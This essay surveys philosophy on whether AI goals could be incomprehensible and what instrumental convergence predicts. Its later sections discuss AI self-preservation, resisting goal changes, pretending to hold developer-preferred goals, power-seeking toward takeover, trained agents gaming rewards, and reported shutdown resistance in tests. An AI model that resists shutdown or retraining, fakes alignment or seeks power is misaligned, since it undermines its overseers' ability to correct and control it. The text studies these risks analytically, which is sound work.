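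Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a real AI to want only cubes. Their more realistic example is the imaginary AI with 200 strange desires. It is much harder to picture what that AI would do with a galaxy, and explaining it would take far more than a sentence. Readers who know only the cube-maker might watch for a machine with one absurd obsession and fail to recognise one with 200 desires, most of which looked harmless.

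## Whether some goals lie beyond human understanding

An AI with 200 strange desires would be hard to picture, but a patient person could still learn what each desire was. Other goals might be impossible for even a patient person to understand fully. People might lack the concepts to state a goal. They might be able to state it without understanding it, as someone can copy out a sentence in a language they can't read. Or they might understand the goal but not why anyone would want it, which is how most people react to the AI that counts sand.

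### Goals too long to read

It is easy to construct a goal that people could write down but not understand. Suppose an AI's goal is to bring about whatever a certain neural network scores highly, and the network has a trillion numerical parameters. Anyone with a copy of the network has an exact statement of the goal. But someone reading one parameter a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to read them all. A million people could divide up the parameters and finish in under twelve days, but none of them would then know what the AI was trying to bring about.

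People may be able to understand a goal even if its full description is too long to read. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells, far too many for anyone to read through, yet people can usually guess what their friends want by considering what they would want themselves. Similarly, an enormous neural network might score futures only by how many paperclips they contain. An AI's goal would be beyond human understanding only if no description short enough for a person to take in came close to predicting how the AI scores futures.

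Goals that nobody could state at all are harder to find, though mathematics guarantees that some exist. Suppose the possible outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a goal sorts them into wanted and unwanted. Every computer program that can do such sorting can also be put in a numbered list. Some goal treats outcome 1 in the opposite way from the first program, outcome 2 in the opposite way from the second, and so on. It differs from every program on at least one outcome, so no program can compute it, and no AI that runs on a computer could reliably tell which outcomes it favours. People could copy the program and data that a real AI's goal depends on, so if they can't say what the goal is, they probably lack a concept for it.

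### What it is like to be a bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some facts about other minds are beyond the reach of human concepts. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, using the echoes of their shrieks to detect the distance, size, shape and movement of things around them. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be one. He can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic, but then he is imagining only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. Imagination draws on a person's own experience, and he argues that adding to that experience or subtracting from it will never produce the bat's.

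Nagel argues that our inability to conceive of something doesn't show that there is nothing precise there to conceive. Intelligent Martians might be unable to form any idea of what it is like to be human, and might conclude that there was nothing precise to form an idea of, but we know they would be wrong.

Nagel's argument is about experience, and outsiders can learn a good deal about another creature's goals without sharing its experiences. He accepts that a bat's body and behaviour give us good reason to think it feels some version of hunger, fear and lust. We also know what a bat chasing a moth is trying to get, and can tell whether it succeeds. His argument matters most for goals that concern experience itself. If bats loved a certain texture of echo as people love a chord in music, we could record which echoes they sought out but never learn what was so good about them. An AI with experiences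 of its own might have many goals like this, but this limit on our understanding would not apply to a paperclip-maker that felt nothing.

Nagel also allows for partial understanding. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and he suggests that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like.

### Concepts that a mind cannot form

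The philosopher Colin McGinn describes a more general limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn argues that minds, like bodies, are biological products and so suit some tasks better than others, and that nothing in the idea of reality implies that humans can understand all of it.

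McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it could not explain why iron rusts, but it might notice that rust needed explaining and be puzzled forever. He thinks humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows people their own experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. He regards the long history of failed attempts to explain this as suggestive but far from conclusive evidence that humans can't.

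A superintelligence might pursue a goal that humans could not conceive. A monkey watching physicists look for a new particle would be in a similar position. It would see them dig a tunnel, fill it with metal and stare at screens. It might learn when they took breaks, but it could watch for years without learning what the tunnel was for.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of one. His evidence is mostly that people feel baffled, which supports only the second. People can have an accurate theory that they can't intuitively grasp. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, though many admit they can't picture what it describes.

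People can also understand a false theory perfectly well. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre. This is the more worrying possibility with an AI's goals. Someone could have a clear and satisfying account of what an AI wanted, but feeling that they understood it would not be evidence that the account was right.

### Ways of being that humans cannot reach

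Bostrom applies the comparison with animals to goals in *Transhumanist Values*, an essay in favour of enhancing human abilities. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophies, and he thinks we may be equally unable to form a realistic idea of what a radically enhanced human, or "posthuman", would care about. He argues that our thoughts, feelings and activities depend on how long we live, how much we can keep in mind and which senses we have. These could all have been different, so the human way of being is probably a tiny part of what is physically possible. Someone who expected to live in good health for a thousand years might have projects and friendships of a kind that nobody now has time for.

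Bostrom suspects that some of these unreachable ways of being are extremely valuable, even for us. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. You could therefore have values you had never heard of. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that this kind of case for enhancement fails and leaves posthumanity "an unintelligible concept with no moral force".

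Vaccari's objection is serious for anybody deciding whether to become posthuman. You might need a different brain to become fully acquainted with a posthuman's pleasures, and it is unclear why you should now trust the judgement of whoever had that brain. But the objection doesn't count against the possibility of beings whose goals we can't understand.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert argues that humans probably have mental limits they cannot notice, because other species do. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert adds that brains use a lot of energy, which is a reason to doubt that our ancestors evolved much more intelligence than they needed. Mathematics may not free us from these limits, because people write all of it in finite strings of symbols, as they do with ordinary language.

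Even asking about things we can't conceive is difficult, since we have to use concepts we already have. Wolpert raises the idea of asking our AI successors. If they answered in our concepts, they would have to leave out whatever those concepts can't express, and we couldn't follow an answer that used their own. They might at least tell us that we were missing something.

The inference from other species' limits to our own is weaker than it first appears. Paramecia and chimpanzees lack writing and scientific instruments, which people have used to study things we cannot sense, such as radio waves. If these tools let a species keep extending what it can understand, the limits of animals without them are a poor guide to ours.

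### Whether people can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans can understand anything that can be explained. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. Another mind might be faster than ours or hold more at once, but Deutsch thinks we could make up the difference with machines. He also thinks that believing in a part of nature that nobody could ever explain is much like believing in magic.

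Deutsch (2019) uses the word "people" for humans and other entities that can think this way. He argues that understanding any of them requires traditionally human concepts, such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality. If so, we already have the main concepts needed to understand an artificial person. According to the interview programme Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch believes the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever fully understand it.

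Another interviewer, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubted that people could expand the memory and speed of their brains so easily. He also mentioned a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans had the lowest level of literacy, and so could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. If some of them could never explain quantum computing, Deutsch's claim does not hold for every human.

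One reader in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, objected that only a machine with infinite memory is universal, because a finite mind can hold only theories up to a certain size. A difference in the amount of memory therefore becomes a difference in kind. Another reader pointed out that we couldn't think of an example of something humans can't think of, so we can't confirm from the inside that we can understand everything.

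The trillion-parameter goal shows why universality may not be enough for understanding. In principle, a person could calculate by hand how the network would score a particular future. With one multiplication and one addition per parameter, at one operation a second, this would take about 63,000 years. The answer would be correct, but calculating it would not give the person a grasp of the goal, just as someone can add up a bank's accounts without learning the bank's plans.

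Deutsch could reply that an explanation is much shorter than a full calculation. If no shorter account could capture the pattern of the scores, they contain nothing to explain, just as a list of random numbers contains nothing to understand. This reply is consistent, but it means that some goals could be beyond people even if Deutsch is right that they can understand anything explicable. People might be able to explain exactly how an AI came to have such a goal and still have no idea what the AI would do with a galaxy.

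### Whether we could recognise a wholly alien mind

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that it makes sense to speak of a mind whose concepts have nothing in common with ours. A quick argument for this is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity in our own language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but needs an argument, because asserting it without one would make being translatable part of the definition of a language.

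Davidson argues that to treat sounds as speech, we have to credit the speaker with many precise beliefs and intentions, and we can't do that without translating much of what they say. With a complete stranger, we know neither what the words mean nor what the speaker believes. Davidson thinks the only way to begin is to assume that the speaker is right about most things. Suppose a ketch, a type of boat, sails by, and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has a good view, he probably uses "yawl" differently from you, rather than being mistaken about the boat. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this, so whenever we succeed in interpreting someone, we find that we agree with them about most things.

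Davidson considers a way round this, in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

Nagel would object that what we could recognise doesn't determine what exists. Davidson has an answer for languages, because he holds that we have no idea of what it is for sentences to be true apart from translating them. But his argument concerns speakers, and a machine could have a goal without speaking. It might, for example, spend years arranging asteroids and, whenever something knocked one out of place, put it back or find a substitute. We would then have good evidence that the machine was aiming at something, even if we never worked out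 what made one arrangement better than another.

Davidson also accepts that translation can fail in places if enough of it succeeds elsewhere. A machine that could arrange asteroids would probably agree with us about gravity, metals and fuel, but it might still have one goal that we couldn't translate. His argument is a good reason to doubt that any mind we could talk to would be completely alien, but it doesn't rule out a single incomprehensible goal.

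### A saucer of mud

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in her book *Intention* (1957), discussed a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he answers that he just wants it. Anscombe thought that a listener who took him seriously would keep asking whether the mud is a symbol of something, whether he enjoys it, or whether he wants something to call his own. Until he gives an answer of this kind, we don't really understand him, though we know exactly what he is asking for.

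Warren Quinn, another philosopher, later described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or anything else. Quinn argued that this state gives the man no reason to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good in their being on. Philosophers use the phrase "the guise of the good" for the idea that people want things only because they seem good in some way.

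If every goal has to seem good in some way to the agent that has it, the sand-counting AI must either see something good in having counted the sand or not have a goal. But even if philosophers decided that it did not strictly want to count the sand, it would still count it. Anscombe herself wrote that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it. The AI shows this sign, though Anscombe applied it only to creatures with sensation.

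Quinn's example can be used better against such machines. The radio man, as Quinn describes him, only reacts to the radios around him, and that simple urge would not lead him to leave one radio off today so that he could turn on fifty next year. Perhaps a state can guide long-term planning only if it represents some outcomes as better than others, and perhaps that is all it means for something to seem good.

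This is plausible, but the sand-counter meets the requirement, because it ranks outcomes by how many grains it has counted. If "good" means only "higher in the agent's ranking", every planner pursues what seems good to it, and the requirement rules out no goals. If "good" means something a human could appreciate, such as pleasure or beauty, someone would have to show that a machine can't plan without it. Anscombe and Quinn don't show this, because their examples are about how people make sense of human actions.

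When a man says he wants mud, people keep asking him why, because other people nearly always turn out to have a familiar reason for what they want. He probably has one too and hasn't said what it is. We have much less reason to expect this of a machine with a very different origin, so our failure to understand why it would have a goal would be weak evidence that it didn't have that goal.

### Goals that nobody had thought of

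What baffles one generation may also make sense to a later one. *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how people have come to value things their ancestors had never conceived of. In 379, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa gave the first known outright condemnation of slavery in a sermon. All large civilisations had slaves, and even the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wanted masters to treat slaves humanely, did not question the institution. Gregory argued that nobody could own a human being, because God had made humans in his own image. Almost everyone ignored him, and Nielsen estimates that about 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea and slowly began to act on it.

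Nielsen calls moral ideas such as turning the other cheek new "moral primitives", because later generations build on them and can hardly believe that someone had to think of them. Before anyone thought of turning the other cheek, people who had been injured could choose between revenge, restraint and giving in, but they could not reject turning the other cheek, because it had not occurred to them. He pictures the known kinds of good as part of a larger space of possible good that people can gradually explore.

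His most detailed example is much more recent. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, between identical twins, and within a few years people had considered donating one to a stranger. According to a 1971 paper that Nielsen cites, the idea seemed "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In the late 1990s, an American nurse named Joyce Roush surprised a surgeon by offering a kidney to anyone who needed it, and in 1999 a 13-year-old boy received it. More than 50 people then called the hospital to volunteer.

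In 2003 Zell Kravinsky, a wealthy businessman, became the 134th American to donate a kidney without choosing who would get it. He had read that about one donor in 4,000 died, and reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. His wife was furious. Several thousand people have now made such donations, though others still think they are a mistake, and Nielsen admits he is frightened of making one himself.

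In 1971, people could state the goal of giving a kidney to a stranger and knew what it involved, but few could see why a healthy person would want to. Safer surgery, Roush's example and arguments like Kravinsky's helped many of them see why, without any change to their brains. People can extend the range of evil goals in the same way. Nielsen cites Hannah Arendt's view that the Nazis invented a new kind of crime, the attempt to destroy an entire people, and that such a crime is more likely to happen again once it has happened.

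However, every new idea in Nielsen's essay fits into a sentence or two, and the people who thought of it could explain it to others. His examples therefore give little reason to expect that we could learn to grasp a goal with a trillion parameters, or what a bat might love about an echo. Nielsen thinks only humans can now invent new kinds of good, but that artificial general intelligence will probably change this. If humanity took more than a thousand years to catch up with one bishop's idea, it might fall much further behind a machine that had such ideas every day.

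## What can be predicted about a mind whose goals are unknown

People might be able to predict some of what a machine would do even if they never understood what it wanted. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the difficulty first, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now even a story about travel between the planets seemed to need characters they could not imagine. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence, a story the editor John Campbell rejected with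 the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would be formidable, but Vinge thought a deeper kind of superiority would matter more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to experience a thousand years of life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Arbital accepts part of Vinge's claim. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so we can't predict every move of a much better player. Yampolskiy (2019) argues more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. But Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would try to win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example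 of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't guess which way he will turn at each junction, but you can be confident that he will get you there.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical chess program that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's moves. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose only to Deep Blue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the random program makes it, but probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue does.

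These predictions depend on knowing the goal, as *Belief in Intelligence* acknowledges. If you didn't know where your friend was going, his skill as a driver wouldn't help you predict where you would end up. A version of Deep Blue with the goal of losing would have been just as hard to predict move by move, and its programmers would have been wrong to expect it to win.

You could still predict a few things about the journey. Your friend will probably stay on the road, and if the tank is nearly empty he will stop for petrol. Arbital similarly suggests that people who found a huge alien machine could recognise cables for carrying electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

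### Designers, ancestors and useful means

Bostrom describes three ways to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence. One is to find out what its designers wanted, assuming they were competent enough to give it that goal. This works best when programmers write the goal themselves. If they train the system instead, it may learn a different goal that earned the same reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and when researchers moved it elsewhere, it cut down the forest.

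Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that the model understood the request better than the key-collecting agent understood its task, but weaker evidence of what a model would do, since models have cheated on tasks even when they seemed to know what the designers intended.

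Bostrom next suggests predicting a mind's goals from what it inherited. An AI copied from a person's brain might want what that person wanted, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt its goals. Language models inherited their concepts from millions of writers, so we can predict that a model will have a concept of revenge. To predict how vengeful it will usually be, we also need to know about its later training.

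The remaining method is to ask what would be useful to an agent whatever it wanted, as petrol is useful to a driver whatever his destination. Bostrom thinks this method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. It can apply to trained systems as well as hand-written ones, provided they plan ahead to achieve goals. A system that acted mostly from habit might never consider that being switched off would stop it finishing its work.

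### Goals that help with almost anything

Omohundro worked out this idea in 2008 by treating an AI as an economist would treat a rational agent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists the four tendencies Omohundro expected: an AI would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody would have to program these in. Even a chess program whose only goal was to win would have a reason to avoid being switched off mid-game.

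Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests an urge, like hunger. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and we wouldn't usually call that a drive.

His own argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future. Suppose an AI's goal is to count the billion grains of sand on a beach, and it counts a million a day. If someone switches it off after ten days, it will have counted only 1 per cent of them, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own existence. An AI that wanted only to answer the question in front of it would have much less reason to stay in operation.

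The argument that an AI would protect its goal is similar. If engineers changed the goal from counting sand to counting shells, the AI would stop counting sand, so the change would be a disaster by the standard of its current goal. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal is even more important than survival for software. A program could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on, but a copy with a different goal would not help achieve the original one.

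Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals. A paperclip-maker might lose good deals because nobody trusts it, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify the change.
- Others care what its goals are. It might change them to please those others, or to frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that is moved by compassion.
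- Part of its goal costs too much to store. It might delete a long list of preferences about situations that will almost certainly never arise.

People also change their goals knowingly. A couple may decide to have a child although they don't especially like children, because they expect to love the child for its own sake.

The exceptions that involve other agents could matter a good deal for AI, because developers care about their systems' goals and can retrain them. An AI might have good reason to adopt the goals its developers prefer if they could read its goals directly, but if they could see only its behaviour, it might do just as well by pretending to have those goals.

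Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that rationality never requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the next day she leaves the wall unfinished. By then she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but skips a simple step she needs to get one.

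Another participant showed that the answer depends on how an agent evaluates the future. If V₀ is its present goal and V₁, V₂ and so on are the goals it will have later, it could try to maximize either

V₀(day 1) + V₀(day 2) + … or V₁(day 1) + V₂(day 2) + …

An agent that uses the sum on the left judges every day by its present goal, so it will press the button. An agent that uses the sum on the right judges each day by the goal it has on that day, so it would like to acquire goals that are very easy to satisfy. Bostrom's argument is about the first kind of agent. One of the paper's authors accepts, in a comment headed *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. That is enough to predict that agents that choose whatever best serves their present goals will usually try to keep those goals, even if agents that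 choose differently are not irrational.

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips might assign a 99.9 per cent probability to having made them correctly. Checking again could raise that to 99.99 per cent. If the machine has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it will keep checking and acquiring equipment to check with.

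The conclusion can change when an ability takes more resources to maintain than it is worth. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom stresses that even if we know an agent will seek resources, we can't easily predict how, since a superintelligence might find methods nobody had thought of.

### From useful to likely

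Bostrom reasons that since resources would be useful for many goals, many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad objects that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would also have to show that AIs are likely to pursue power so far that people permanently lose control of their future.

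The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that he would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to get it because of the time it would take. Some people have answered that acquiring such things would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He replies that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the downsides will be small without assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

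Gallow therefore tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires he draws at random. He assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that numbers above and below it are equally likely, and that how much Sia wants one world is independent of how much she wants another. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

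In a single decision between two actions, Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either. This is true whatever the actions are, so if one would bring her enormous resources and the other would not, she is no more likely to choose the resources. With three or more actions, however, some can be likelier choices than others. If the numbers come from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an action *A* has a standard deviation of

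σ × √(Σ P(*W* | *A*)²), summed over the possible worlds *W*.

Gallow imagines Sia, an agent whose desires are chosen at random. If the value she places on each possible world has a standard deviation of σ, the expected value of an action with a certain result has the same standard deviation. For an action that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, it is about 0.71σ, because a very good world and a very bad one partly cancel out. An action with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. If Sia can choose between two actions with certain results and one such gamble, she will pick the gamble about 30 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent. Random desires therefore favour actions that leave less to chance, but Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally does so.

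### A small decision tree

Gallow finds another bias when one choice leads to a later one. Suppose Sia must decide today whether to keep her desires or let engineers change them. Tomorrow she will choose between counting sand and counting shells, and the engineers' change would make her choose sand. Three worlds are possible:

| Today | Tomorrow | How much Sia now wants this world |
|---|---|---|
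| Keeps her desires | Counts sand | *x* |
| Keeps her desires | Counts shells | *y* |
| Changes her desires | Counts sand | *z* |

If Sia keeps her desires, she gets whichever of *x* and *y* is higher, so she keeps them unless *z* is the highest of the three. If the three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

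By the same reasoning, Sia is biased towards having more choices later. Suppose she knows she will be offered five different prizes, one a day, and that the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first day's prize only if she wants it more than the other four, so there is a four in five chance that she will wait.

A bias towards options that leave more choices open can favour risking death, even though the dead make no choices. Gallow gives the example of Sia, an agent with random desires, who can take a safe option that ends the game and keeps her alive, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette, so other things being equal she is more likely to play. Gallow also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion will say 500,000,000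 more often than 456,034, but it would be foolish to bet on either. He concludes that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping those desires in many decisions, but that these biases give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

Gallow's results depend on treating each world's value as independent of the others. A paperclip-maker, however, values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, even if it spent a year collecting steel in one of them. For Sia, the values of those two worlds are unrelated, so steel's usefulness for making paperclips gives her no general reason to collect it. Gallow allows this because an agent might care about what it does as well as the result, and might dislike taking time off from its favourite activity. But drawing desires this way makes almost every agent care about such things and removes most of the patterns that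 make resources useful to people.

### Power as a range of options

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals would give an agent reason to seek power. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and his colleagues, which compares what an agent would do if the same rewards were assigned to different situations. Suppose shutdown leads to one permanent state, while entering a room lets the agent settle in any of three others. If the four states have different rewards, then in three quarters of the possible arrangements the highest reward is in the room, and a patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

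Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had a hundred states, each with a slightly different way of counting sheep, about 97 per cent of arrangements would, by the same method, favour going there instead of to the room. Either engineers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, which would make counting states a poor guide to behaviour. The result depends on how finely someone describes the options, as with the dinner that we could divide into a thousand outcomes by moving the salt.

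Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids some of these problems by defining power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between them. His agents maximize expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. He draws their utilities at random and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

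Suppose one position offers an agent every option that a second does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the extra options let the agent improve on every gamble available in the second position, whatever its goals, it is practically certain to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can either do nothing, as if it were dead, or act. An agent with random goals may also accept some loss or risk to gain power.

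But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- The power to exclude lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each.
- The power to promote lets it give one outcome a chance of 1/2 and leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

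An agent that is satisfied with any outcome except one should exclude the bad one, which raises its chance of a good result from 5/6 to 1. An agent that is satisfied with only one outcome should promote it, which raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2. We therefore need to know how many outcomes would satisfy an agent to predict whether it will want the power to exclude outcomes or the power to promote them.

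This difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chooses. Nearly every agent would find that attractive unless its present prospects were already very good or it would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. Instrumental reasoning is therefore most informative about a machine that could overpower everyone else, and much less informative about one with rivals of similar strength. In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any request, all of them have absolute power over the toppings, though people who want different things and won't give way can't all have such power.

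Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's results apply when an agent can reach the same outcomes by more than one route and doesn't mind which it takes. If the agent does care, reaching a state of affairs by seizing power is a different outcome from reaching it honestly, so the more powerful position no longer offers everything the weaker one does. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be strongly averse to seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think an attraction to power equally likely. Developers who train a system against seizing power do know something about its preferences. Chin notes that resistance to shutdown in tests differed widely between companies' models, which suggests that training choices make a large difference.

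### When motives are strange as well as unknown

Carlsmith hopes that developers can build AIs that refuse to seize power, even if their motives are not very human. He concedes that this would be harder to check if the motives were strange, because people would find it harder to predict how they would apply in a particular case. We usually predict what an honest friend will do by imagining ourselves in his place. We expect him to keep quiet about a surprise party and to admit that he dented our car, though nobody has given us a rule that separates the two cases. If an AI has a concept that only resembles honesty, our own reaction to a new situation is a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

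Instrumental reasoning can help us predict that an AI with long-term goals would find more computing power useful, however strange those goals are. But it isn't enough to predict whether the AI will lie to get more, because that depends on what the AI counts as lying and how much it minds doing it. Developers can learn a good deal about that by testing the AI in many unfamiliar situations, but they can't safely test the one they most need to know about, in which the AI really could take control.
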